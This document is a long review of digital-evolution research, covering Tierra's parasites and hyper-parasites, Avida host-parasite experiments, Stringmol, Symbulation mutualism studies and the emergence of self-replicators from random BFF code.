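45aaa cannot reproduce in a soup of its own. It still contains the call to 1100, and when it executes that call, the search continues beyond its own 45 instructions into the code around it. If an ancestor lies within range, 45aaa's processor runs the ancestor's copy procedure with the addresses and size that 45aaa has measured for itself, producing another 45aaa. The mutant parent also has to borrow a copy procedure, because the flipped bit removed the label from its own. The host loses no processor time, since the parasite runs the borrowed code on its own processor, so the two compete only for space. The parasite executes about 450 instructions in the copying loop, compared with the ancestor's 800, so with equal slices of processor time it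 copies itself nearly twice as fast.

Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million executed instructions, which is unsurprising given his settings. Flipping one particular bit of the ancestor's 400 is enough to create a parasite. At his copying error rates, that flip should occur about once every 4 to 10 million executed instructions, and random flips in a full soup should add another about every 8 million. Other mutations can also create parasites. The change resembles a thought experiment by Koonin and his co-authors, in which a replicator loses its copying machinery but keeps whatever gets it copied.

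### Immune hosts, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Programs of 79 instructions took over some of the soups for long periods, and parasites kept appearing among them but did not spread. Ray tested one of these hosts, 79aab, by placing a single parasite, 45aaa, between two copies of it. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. When he repeated the test with the ancestor as host, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely.

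In Levy's explanation of this kind of immunity, a parasite needs to find its own position and size in its processor's registers after running the host's code. An immune host's code does not preserve them, so the parasite lacks the information it needs to make a second copy. The host loses its own record too and has to measure itself again each time, which takes processor time. Levy adds that the defence made hosts longer, but 79aab is one instruction shorter than the ancestor, so immune programs may not all have worked in the same way.

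A parasite of 51 instructions, 51aao, overcame the immunity of 79aab. It descended from 45aaa in one step, when seven instructions replaced one. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reports that parasites could overcome this sort of immunity by measuring themselves again before each copy, which restores the lost record. The extra code takes time to copy, so it would be a handicap among ancestors. Among immune hosts, however, 51aao persisted and 45aaa did not. The extra length alone was not enough, because Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length against 79aab and none could invade.

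Ray did not know where the seven instructions had come from. The simulator only flips bits and never inserts code. Parasites, however, make inexact copies, which moves pieces of code from one program to another. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but he suspected that parasites run into dead and half-finished programs as readily as live ones. This shuffling of code kept evolution going after he switched the mutations off.

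Some hosts went beyond immunity and became hyper-parasites, programs that exploit parasites for their own copying. One of them, 80gai, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and two of the changes let it exploit parasites. Its copy procedure ends by jumping to the program's own reproduction cycle instead of returning control to the caller. After every copy, 80gai also measures itself again and writes its position and size into the registers of whichever processor is running the code. A parasite that calls the procedure therefore gets one copy of itself, and then its processor makes more copies of 80gai.

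Levy writes that hyper-parasites constantly examined themselves for parasites and attacked when they detected one. Ray's description of the code contains no such check. An 80gai measures itself after every copy, and it runs the same instructions whether or not the soup contains parasites. The apparent counter-attack happens when a parasite's processor runs the self-measuring code and ends up with a different address.

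The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Ray told Levy that this happened around 550 million instructions, and that he had not expected to see parasites again. Most of the programs left in the soup were now close relatives, and forms evolved that could reproduce only next to one another. In one of these, 61acg, the jump back to the measuring code leads to a template at the end of the program instead of the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the search finds that neighbour's end, and execution runs off the neighbour and into the start of 61acg. Without such a neighbour, 61acg cannot reproduce. Ray's explanation is that this fragile arrangement succeeded because it let programs shrink. They could cut their templates from four marks to three, which leaves only eight possible templates, and passing jumps between neighbours made up for some of the shortage.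 The social programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor.

Cheaters then invaded. The cheater genotype 27aab has only 27 instructions and reproduces when it lies between two social programs. As execution passes from one social program to the other, it enters the cheater's code, which puts the cheater's position and size into the registers. The social program's processor then copies the cheater.

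The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray reports that immunity evolved in some runs and that hyper-parasitism sometimes did, so not every run went through every stage. Each genotype did well against the programs that were common when it appeared, but none was the best in general. As each one spread, it changed which programs would do well next. Baez showed that average fitness need not rise when a replicator's fitness depends on which others are common.

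### Ecological tests with evolution switched off

To study competition by itself, Ray set the mutation rates to zero and required programs to breed true. The host and parasite populations then rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations do. When the parasite 45aaa was rare, it multiplied faster than the ancestor. As hosts became scarce, more and more parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their failed calls moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered.

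Next he set genotypes of different lengths against one another, without parasites. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a small, exactly repeating cycle. Against the 79-instruction program, a program of 93 instructions died out after about 6 million executed instructions. Although shorter, a program of 89 instructions died out in under 1 million, because it executed about 40 per cent more instructions than normal to make a copy. Selection acted on copying time, and length mattered only so far as it affected that time.

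In another test, Ray filled a soup with 20 size classes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest were left. He then set up the same community with the parasite 45aaa added, and after the same number of instructions 16 size classes were left, counting the parasite. According to Ray, the parasite holds back the most successful host, which leaves room for weaker ones. Ecologists call a species with this effect a keystone species. The difference is large, but Ray describes only one run of each kind.

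He also split the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, that could reproduce only together. They formed a stable partnership, but he did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved without his help.

### Long runs and two extinctions

When programs received processor time in proportion to their size, the soups changed little for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, and programs of 80-odd instructions dominated. Then, within another 1 or 2 million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. After that, long quiet periods alternated with periods of turmoil. During the worst turmoil, no program produced offspring of even its own length.

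Ray saw two of these communities die. In both cases the dominant programs had just grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the mutation rate stayed the same. At Ray's copying error rates, only 25 to 57 per cent of the copies of a 1,400-instruction program are faultless, before counting other kinds of mutation. In one community, the last few programs that could reproduce had only sterile offspring. Ray thought that the genomes had "melted", and the error threshold predicts something similar. Selection had favoured longer programs, or at least had not stopped them, up to a length at which hardly any could copy themselves accurately.

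In runs that favoured small programs, the shortest self-sufficient replicator had 22 instructions. It executed 146 instructions to make its first copy, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. Evolution was fastest when copying errors affected about one program in four per generation. At higher rates, the community often died out. Coexisting programs were most varied at somewhat lower rates, one in 8 or 16.

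### What the rules permitted

Ray did not design Tierra's parasites, and this is better documented than most claims about undesigned behaviour. The ancestor's complete listing contains no code for exploiting other programs. Ray also recorded each new genotype's immediate ancestor, and for the parasite 45aaa he could identify the bit that changed.

Ray's design, however, created the opportunity for parasitism. If the simulated operating system had let each program run only its own code, or if templates had matched only inside a program's own block, 45aaa's call would have failed every time and it would have left no descendants. Protection against overwriting prevented Tierran programs from bombing each other, the main form of attack in Core War. Ray himself noted that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which interactions between programs are possible, and that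 programs then evolve to exploit them.

At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a creature whose genome was only 36 instructions long but which occupied 72 instructions of memory. He named it 72etq after the larger number. It doubled its calculated size before claiming a block of memory for its offspring. In that run, the slicer allocated processor time in proportion to block size, so the offspring received twice the time it would have received for a block the size of its genome. This rule was meant to make selection neutral between long and short genomes, but it was based on the size of the block, which a program could enlarge without lengthening its genome. The creature also copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop.

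The slicer's power also determined how much a parasite gained from being short. With equal slices, 45aaa's shortness nearly doubled its copying speed. With slices proportional to size, it also got less processor time and lost most of that advantage. Almost everything Ray reported about parasite ecology comes from soups in which he had set the slicer to favour small programs. Tierra had no explicit fitness function, but the power the experimenter chose determined whether programs evolved towards 22 instructions or several hundred.

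Programs could live longer by making fewer errors, because the reaper removed error-prone programs sooner. But the adaptations that Ray describes in detail, from immunity to the unrolled loop, concern how a program gets copied and whose processor does the copying. The programs persisted as lineages. At least early in a run, an individual program usually had one offspring and then died.

Ray's ecological terms also need some caution, as he acknowledged. He was a trained ecologist, and he found parasites, immunity and keystone species. "It seems that what we see is what we know," he wrote. But the mechanisms do not depend on the terms. A reader can follow 45aaa's instructions one at a time and arrive at the same result without calling the program a parasite.

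### Whether new forms kept appearing

In 1991 Ray said that he would count a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, and he described Tierra as showing both. He later changed his mind about open-ended evolution, writing in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich adaptation, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". By his own definition, Tierra was therefore not alive. There had already been signs of this in the runs that favoured small programs. In each run, the programs shrank only to a certain limit, which was 22 instructions in one run and 27 and 30 in others.

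Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured what had happened to complexity. Length is a poor guide, because a genome can fill up with instructions that make no difference. He therefore asked how many of the 32 instructions could stand at each place without changing what the program does. To find out what a program does, he ran it against other programs from the same soup, two at a time. If *n<sub>i</sub>* instructions are interchangeable at place *i* of a program of length *ℓ*, a simple estimate of its complexity is

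$$C=\ell-\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\log_{32}n_i$$

A place adds 1 to the total if only one instruction works there, and nothing if any instruction does. Standish applied this idea, and a more thorough version of it, to a run of 6 billion instructions with slices proportional to size. The run yielded 26 distinct types of behaviour. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run, but complexity did not grow. On the thorough measure the ancestor scored about 70, and none of the other types scored higher. A program 397 instructions long, which appeared after 3.3 billion instructions, scored 34. The parasite 45aaa appeared in this run after about 2 million instructions.

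In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish then varied the slicer's power from 0.9 to 1 in runs of up to 10 billion instructions. He knew from earlier work that genomes shrank at values below 0.9. At 1, they lengthened until a single program filled more than half the memory, leaving no room for its offspring, and the soup died. The most complex programs appeared at about 0.95 to 0.96. One of them had nearly twice the ancestor's complexity, but it arose within the first 50 million instructions, and only simple types appeared in that run after 4.1 billion. He also replaced the usual random-number generator, which is a short program and so can add no new information, with one that drew on physical noise in the computer. The result looked slightly better, but the difference was probably not statistically significant. Standish called the whole experiment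 a small pilot and said that it gave no evidence of open-ended growth.

Standish's measure covers individual programs, and he suggested that the complexity of the whole community might be a better thing to measure. Ray thought the community did become more complex before it stalled, but nobody seems to think it continued to do so. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a test that sorts evolving systems by whether their adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded. According to Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, it also argued that no known artificial system matched the unbounded activity of the fossil record. Maley then built toy models that passed the test, but he found them so unimpressive that he concluded the test was missing something. More than twenty years later, *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021)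 described Tierra's evolution as petering out, and the search for a system whose evolution does not peter out as unfinished.

The usual explanation is that Tierra's world was too simple. Memory was uniform and processor time came in regular slices, so once the programs had found the efficient ways to copy themselves and the main ways to exploit one another, they had little left to adapt to. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* makes a related criticism of Tierra and similar systems, arguing that their designers had thought hard about the individual organism but not enough about the environment and the interactions it allows.

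### Tierra on a network

Ray responded with a plan for a larger and less uniform world. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) described a region of the Internet where digital organisms could evolve freely, using processor time donated by the owners of connected computers. The programs would travel between real machines but still run inside the simulated computer on each one. The software ran at low priority and slept whenever somebody was using the machine, so the environment varied as people's working habits changed the available processor time.

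The seed program for this network was much more elaborate than the old ancestor. It had ten "cells", or parts that run in parallel. Two of them each copied half the genome. The other eight each collected data about a different computer, compared the results and recommended where to send the next offspring. The program thus represented conditions on eight machines and used them to pick a destination, which is closer to having a goal than anything in the original soup. Ray had written the code for this by hand, and selection initially removed it.

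Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* reported that the sensing cells disappeared in every early test. Joseph Hart, a programmer who worked with Ray, then found bugs in the code behind the sensory system. The bugs would explain the losses, since eight cells that collect unreliable data use processor time without benefiting the program. A new run began in November 1997 on 150 computers around the world, and this time programs with both kinds of cell survived. The researchers saw three cases in which a gene had duplicated and the two copies had begun to diverge.

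The best result came later, when the sensing work split between two sets of cells and the number of cell types rose from two to three. Ray took this as a first sign of the growth in complexity he was looking for, but he acknowledged that no evolving program had yet held more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody could tell how far digital evolution might go. Standish judged the project a mixed success because the programs had kept their several cell types despite mutation but had not gone on to become more complex.

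## Avida and other controlled experiments with hosts and parasites

Thomas Ray compared a Tierra soup that contained parasites with one that did not, but he described only one run of each, so chance may account for part of the difference. Later researchers ran the same experiment dozens of times with different random numbers and compared the results with control runs that differed in one respect. Many of them used Avida, which Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna (2023), in *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, call the most widely used software for research on digital evolution. Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, stress its detailed control over an experiment's settings and its tools for measuring what evolves.

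### Separate memories and paid work

An Avida organism copies itself much as a Tierran one does, on its own simulated processor. Tierra's programs share one memory and can run one another's code, but each Avida organism has its own protected memory and runs only the code inside it. Ray's parasite 45aaa could not have reproduced in Avida, because it relied on its host's code to copy itself.

Avida also has no reaper. Each organism occupies one cell of a grid. A newborn goes into a nearby cell, or into any cell at random if the experimenter wants a well-mixed population, and replaces any organism already there. An organism may die of old age if it takes too long to divide. Otherwise its survival depends on chance, because it cannot defend its cell, and its lineage lasts only if it produces offspring faster than others overwrite them.

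The experimenter can also reward organisms with extra processor time for doing logic. Avida gives each organism binary numbers and compares its output with the correct results of nine logic functions. The organisms' only logic instruction is NAND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build the other functions from it. NOT requires one NAND, with the same number as both inputs. EQU, which outputs 1 wherever the bits of two numbers match, requires at least five NANDs, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions.

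People set part of the selection in Avida. An organism that computes EQU has an advantage only because an experimenter chose to reward EQU with processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), started from a hand-written ancestor that could only copy itself, though researchers have since found other self-copiers by random search. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports that 23 of the 50 populations in that experiment evolved EQU when experimenters also rewarded the eight simpler functions, and that EQU emerged only when simpler functions were rewarded. Selection can evidently assemble a complicated routine from simpler ones. We learn less about persistence from this result, because people chose which routines to reward.

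### Slower programs that beat faster ones

Theory predicts that when copying errors are frequent, a program can do better by tolerating errors than by copying itself quickly. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke and four colleagues, tested this "survival of the flattest" in Avida. They bred two populations from each of 40 ancestors under identical conditions, except that one population's mutation rate was four times the other's. This stage lasted 1,000 generations, according to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003).

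In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population, and in two of those pairs it was more than ten times as fast. The team then made the two programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won every contest at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower program drove it to extinction when the rate was high enough. Because the team had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in speed, it was harder for the slower programs to win than it would have been in randomly chosen pairs.

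Wilke and Adami explain the switch with a simple model in which a mutation either makes no difference or is fatal. A strain's growth rate is then its copying speed, *σ*, multiplied by the share of its offspring that survive mutation. If *μ* is the average number of mutations per copy and *α* measures the strain's vulnerability to them, strain A beats strain B when

$$\sigma_A e^{-\alpha_A\mu}>\sigma_B e^{-\alpha_B\mu}$$

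In their example, A copies itself 10 per cent faster than B but is twice as vulnerable to mutation (*α* is 0.4 against 0.2). A wins below 0.48 mutations per copy and loses above that. A larger gap in speed takes more mutation to overcome. Since *α* lies between 0 and 1, a slower replicator in this model cannot overcome a tenfold gap below 2.3 mutations per copy.

It was unclear how the slower programs tolerated so many errors. They had not simply added spare code, since robustness also evolved when genomes could not change length. Wilke and Adami thought the programs had recoded the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, with some redundancy and without some highly optimised routines. Whatever the method, the programs did not need to be able to detect damage. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* argues that fitness includes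 robustness as well as copying speed, so these results are consistent with the survival of the fittest.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But they found that the mutation rate at which the winner changed depended on the random priorities Avida gives organisms when they first compete for processor time. The original study had used one set of priorities for all of a pair's contests. When Comas and his colleagues drew new priorities for each contest, the average switching point rose from about 1.4 mutations per copy to 2.0, though in one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

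These rates are also high by natural standards. RNA viruses are among the fastest-mutating replicators known, yet they have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so Comas and colleagues warned against applying the numbers to them. The effect itself has more support. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that other researchers extended the experiments to phages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* finds the effect in simulated organisms whose genes act less directly on their traits. It adds that a population can keep a fast but fragile design if its genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits.

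### Parasites that researchers built

Tierra's parasites arose by mutation, whereas researchers introduced Avida's, which then coevolved with their hosts. ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, credits Luis Zaman with introducing them. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria wrote both the parasite program and the rule by which it infects hosts, and they describe them in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (2011).

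The first parasite was 80 instructions long and its host was 320. Both could only copy themselves and compute NOT. A host finishes copying itself with a "divide" instruction, while a parasite uses "inject", which tries to put its offspring inside a randomly chosen organism. This succeeds if the organism has no parasite yet and shares at least one logic function with the parasite. The parasite then runs inside the host and takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time, whereas Ray's 45aaa took none from its host.

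In Avida experiments by Zaman and his co-authors, a host needs a resource to reproduce and can obtain it only by computing a logic function. Any parasite that computes the same function can infect the host. The host can escape by switching to a different function, but parasites can then evolve that function too. The researchers modelled this rule on the bacterium *E. coli* and a phage that enters it through the same surface receptors the bacterium uses to take in food.

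The researchers removed the instructions that would let a host start extra threads of its own, because those threads would leave the parasite with a smaller share of the host's processor time. They also cleared infections whenever a host divided, so a parasite could not pass directly into its host's offspring.

In the 2011 experiments, hosts with parasites were more diverse than hosts without them. The difference was 1.78 on a standard diversity index, equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. When the team stopped all mutation halfway through, a difference of 1.15 remained, equivalent to about three times as many types. Parasites therefore helped preserve existing variety, as Ray's single comparison in Tierra had suggested.

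### Fifty populations with parasites and fifty without

In the 2014 study, Zaman and colleagues tested whether parasites also make hosts more complex. They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each starting from one host that could compute only NOT. Every run lasted 500,000 updates, with the average host executing 30 instructions per update. All nine functions gave access to the same resource, so computing a harder function brought a host no extra benefit and could even slow it down. The team measured a host's complexity as the minimum number of NANDs needed for the hardest function it computed, from 1 for NOT to 5 for EQU, and averaged this over the population.

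EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. If parasites had made no difference, the chance of all 17 successes occurring in populations with parasites would have been less than two in a million. Average complexity also rose faster and much further with parasites. It rose a little without them, probably because every population began at the lowest complexity at which a host could reproduce, so random change could only increase it. In a further treatment, the team removed the parasites halfway through. Those hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that never had any.

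Under the infection rule, harder functions gave hosts no better protection than easy ones, because a parasite that computes EQU can infect an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite can infect a NOT host. Hosts could have switched back and forth between two easy functions indefinitely, with parasites following them.

The team traced this to the parasites, many of which evolved to compute four or five functions each, while most hosts computed just one. The parasite population could therefore still infect kinds of host that had become rare, so a host that returned to an old function was no safer. It needed a function that few parasites computed, and these were usually harder because the easy ones had evolved first. The researchers call the parasites' lasting ability to infect earlier hosts a "memory". No parasite stores a record of those hosts, but the code for infecting them remains in the population.

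### When the parasites could not respond

Three further treatments tested this explanation by changing or breaking the feedback between hosts and parasites:

- **Challenge:** The team replaced the populations with single programs. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. With no variety among the parasites, hosts became no more complex than those that had evolved alone.
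- **Freeze:** Hosts faced the varied mixture of parasites that had existed halfway through an earlier run. Each new parasite received a genome drawn at random from that mixture, so the parasites could not evolve.
- **Replay:** The mixture changed every 1,000 updates in the same way as in an earlier run, whatever the present hosts did.

Hosts in the freeze and replay treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could evolve in response. The replay result is harder to interpret because parasites died out in 30 of its runs, leaving many hosts without parasites for part of the experiment. Parasites died out in only 3 of 49 runs in the freeze treatment, so its result is better evidence that hosts became more complex because they and their parasites evolved in response to each other.

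Zaman and colleagues also started runs with hosts and parasites that could already compute EQU. Host complexity fell quickly at first, because switching to an easier function was a simple way to escape the parasites. It then settled at about the level that populations starting from NOT had reached, well above that of hosts without parasites. Selection therefore favoured whatever function the current parasites lacked, rather than complexity itself.

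### Genomes that can change quickly

The parasites also changed how mutations affected their hosts. The team took the most common host at the end of each run, tested every possible single-instruction mutation, and counted those that made the host compute a different function without changing the number of functions it computed. These mutations were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

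The researchers also compared pairs of hosts that computed the same functions, because harder functions might have been easier to switch in this way. The hosts from runs with parasites still had more switching mutations. Switching in one step is useful because a host that gains a new function before losing the old one is temporarily exposed to the parasites of both.

A genome that a single mutation could turn to a new use gives a host no immediate benefit. However, the host's descendants are more likely to escape the next parasites, so lineages with such genomes tend to remain. In the contests at high mutation rates, selection had instead favoured genomes that kept working in the same way after a mutation. Both kinds of genome make a lineage more likely to last, and neither requires an organism to represent the danger.

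Host lineages also coexisted for longer when parasites were present. Avida records every birth, so the team could find the most recent common ancestor of all the hosts alive at the end of a run. That ancestor typically lived 3 per cent of the way through runs with parasites and 70 per cent of the way through runs without them, where one lineage had displaced the others much more recently.

### Copiers that became slower

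Parasites arose in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry, without anyone having to write them. In one run, the copiers evolved a self-overwriting step that slowed down all copying. Hickinbotham and colleagues analysed the other runs and found that some way of slowing down copying had evolved in each of them.

To measure the disadvantage of slowness, the team calculated how fast different copiers would multiply with no mutation and hence no new parasites. At one stage, a copier protected against parasites lived alongside an unprotected one that would have multiplied faster in a world free of parasites. The protected copier still took over, evidently because the parasites around it gave it an advantage.

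Two other changes appeared in all the runs. In the original design, binding required two complementary stretches of code. A parasite could carry only one, which let it bind to copiers but not to other parasites. The copiers evolved binding sites that could also stick to sites of the same kind, so parasites began to bind to one another and had less time to bind to copiers. Copying also came to depend on code in the partner program. A short parasite without that code was not copied and could stay bound for a long time in a reaction that produced nothing.

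As a side effect, the self-overwriting step also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because it used the same error-prone instruction as ordinary copying. New kinds of program then appeared faster. Many of the larger changes came from a single mutation that made later copies start or end in the wrong place, which joined pieces of different programs.

New parasites in Stringmol nearly always came from copiers, so they inherited the code that passed the latest checks. Avida's parasites descended separately from the program Zaman's team inserted, and they had to evolve each new function themselves. Parasites drove the evolution of defences in both systems, but this difference in their origins led to different contests.

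### Helpful partners that held their hosts back

Partners that help their hosts, called mutualists, can instead constrain the hosts' diversity and complexity. Two studies from 2026 examined mutualists in Symbulation, a simulator in which hosts carry other programs inside them. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues first repeated Zaman's comparison with 50 runs per condition. Hosts with parasites evolved EQU in 16 runs, close to the 17 in Avida. Hosts with mutualists or no partner never evolved anything harder than NOT.

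Nothing in that experiment rewarded harder functions, so the result alone did not show that mutualists held hosts back. The team therefore made harder functions earn more, from 1 unit of resource for NOT to 16 for EQU. All 50 populations without partners evolved at least one of the second-hardest functions. With mutualists, 48 of 50 populations stayed at NOT, even though their hosts went through more generations.

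The settings may explain this. Each program received 16 steps of processor time per update. A mutualist gave 12 of its steps to the host, and the simulator multiplied them by four, so the host had 64 steps and ran four times as fast as it would alone. The help lasted only while the two computed the same function. The functions one level above NOT carried twice the reward, so a host that switched to one of them would double its reward per result but run at a quarter of the speed. The reward for EQU would more than make up for the lost speed, but a mutation seldom leads straight from NOT to EQU.

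Kelley and colleagues varied both the share of time that mutualists gave and the multiplier. The host speeds in this table follow from those settings:

| Share given | Multiplier | Host speed (alone = 1) | Populations that stayed at NOT, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.75 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 50 |
| 75% | 8 | 7 | 50 |

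Hosts stayed at the logic function NOT more often when they had more to lose by leaving their mutualist partners. Doubling the rewards for harder functions led all but two populations to move beyond NOT. When the mutualists were deleted partway through a run, the hosts quickly evolved harder functions. Hosts also moved beyond NOT when they could gain resources from several functions at once, because they could keep NOT for the partner and add a function with a larger reward.

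In *Saved by the Symbiont*, Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues added periodic disasters that killed hosts at random unless they had a matching mutualist. When disasters were frequent or very deadly, hosts with mutualists evolved hard functions less often. Deaths alone might have caused this by shrinking the population, so the team ran controls in which the same number of hosts died but their partners did not affect which hosts survived. Those hosts regularly evolved hard functions. Without mutualists to protect them, hosts facing the disasters soon died out.

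In the same study, parasites that made disasters deadlier had the reverse effect. When disasters were frequent, hosts evolved the hardest functions, including EQU, although these brought no extra reward. Hosts did not evolve them in any of the controls with random deaths. When disasters were rare and the parasites mild, there was no clear difference.

### What repeated runs can and cannot establish

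Repeated runs show how often an outcome occurs, whereas Ray could usually report only that it had occurred. Nobody can tell from a single history of Tierra whether hyper-parasites were a likely outcome of Ray's rules or a lucky one. In Zaman's experiment, parasites made EQU much more likely to evolve, but it still failed to evolve in 33 of the 50 populations with parasites. Controls, such as the random deaths in Johnson and colleagues' study, can also separate causes that occur together.

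Fifty runs with different random numbers all follow the same rules, so they do not test those rules. Zaman's main result also held in Symbulation, new software with a different instruction set, but Symbulation kept his nine logic functions and the requirement that partners match. Letting a host be rewarded for more than one function was enough to remove the constraint on mutualists. Experimenters decide what a parasite can reach and what a host can do about it, though they do not foresee everything their rules permit. In one case, Avida organisms evolved to stop copying themselves while under test.

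Olson (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, acknowledges that some people doubt whether results from digital organisms apply to biological communities. It is even more doubtful that they apply to ordinary software. Parasites there need only some way to get their code run, not a matching logic function, and hosts have owners who can delete a parasite or repair the fault that let it in. Mutations are also rarer. Zaman's hosts began with an average of one mutation in every four copies and his parasites with one in every two, whereas a file sent from one computer to another normally arrives unchanged. A program that spreads this way may make millions of copies without producing a new variant for selection to act on.

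## Experiments in which self-copying arose from random code

Tierra, and most experiments in Avida, begin with a program that a person wrote to copy itself, so they can show how selection acts on self-copying programs but not how self-copying first arises. Selection for better copying can't explain the first replicator either, because no variant can leave more copies than another before anything copies itself. Several teams have therefore filled a simulated computer with random code, without scoring the programs, and waited to see whether a replicator appeared.

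### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a soup with 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. A program reads and changes its own text through two heads, which mark positions in the text. Four instructions move the heads, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, two add or subtract 1, and two brackets mark the start and end of a loop. The other values do nothing when executed, though a zero under a head can end a loop.

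In each round, or epoch, the simulator joins programs in random pairs. It runs each pair as a single 128-byte program for up to 8,192 steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes made during the run. The simulator never adds or removes programs, but it occasionally changes a byte at random.

One of the replicators that appeared in this soup does its copying with a loop of five characters, `[{.>]`. Both heads start on the first cell of the joined program, and each pass has four steps:

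1. `{` moves the write head one cell to the left. From the first cell it wraps round to the last, at the far end of the neighbour.
2. `.` copies the byte under the read head into the write head's cell.
3. `>` moves the read head one cell to the right.
4. `]` returns to the start of the loop unless the read head is on a zero.

After 64 passes, the loop has written the whole program over the neighbour in reverse order. The copy still works because this replicator's instructions read the same in both directions. Unlike Tierra's ancestor, this loop doesn't count what it copies, so it continues until its time runs out, copying the neighbour's bytes back over identical ones in its own half.

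To detect a takeover without inspecting millions of bytes, the team compressed the soup and calculated

$$H-\frac{K}{n}$$

where *H* is the information per byte that the byte frequencies alone would suggest, *K* is the compressed size in bits and *n* is the number of bytes. For random bytes both terms are close to 8, so the result is near zero. When one program fills the soup, the compressed size collapses and the result jumps. In 1,000 runs, 40 per cent showed such a jump within 16,000 epochs.

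In one run, the team also tagged every byte with its place of origin and traced the first replicator to a single tape at about epoch 2,355. Its loop could not handle zeros, which spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

### What the first replicator needed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. They had ruled out the simpler explanations that the random starting programs already included replicators or that random mutation produced them. Replicators already present should have taken over early, but only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent of runs in which the team planted a hand-written replicator at the start. If natural replicators did as well as the planted one, only about 14 soups in 1,000 can have started with one. About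 half of the runs without random mutation still ended in a takeover, so mutation was not necessary.

However, the experiment had no control that generated new programs at random at the same rate. A soup goes through about a billion interactions in 16,000 epochs, and each interaction can alter two programs. Any process that kept changing programs might eventually have produced a replicator.

In July 2026, members of the same team tested this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, credit Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out to them how quickly randomness finds replicators. They built a detector that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. It runs a program beside random bytes, moves the result to the front, puts new random bytes beside it and repeats this through five generations. It does so along several separate lines of descent and checks how many bytes the results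 share. The team could then count how many programs each method went through before the first replicator:

| Source of new programs | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5 million (2.5 million interactions) |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes in the proportions BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
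| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads exactly one program's length apart. Knierim and colleagues report that the last method has about a 25-fold advantage over BFF, but they divide a number of interactions by a number of programs. Counting programs for both methods gives about 53-fold. The counts come mainly from a variant of BFF in which the read head advances automatically after each copy, so they do not convert directly into epochs of the 2024 experiment.

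Generating whole programs from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does. For a closer comparison, the team kept the programs and gave each byte a 1 in 100 chance of mutating, roughly the rate at which BFF changes bytes before a takeover. With all byte values equally likely, the search now took 440 million programs, compared with BFF's 5 million. It took 19 million with byte values in BFF's own proportions, and 990,000 with the best hand-picked proportions.

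When the rates of change were matched, random mutation outperformed interaction only if someone who knew the language chose the bytes. The reappraisal shows that interaction has no special power to discover replicators, but interaction may still contribute, because the programs in the soup shifted towards useful bytes without anyone choosing them.

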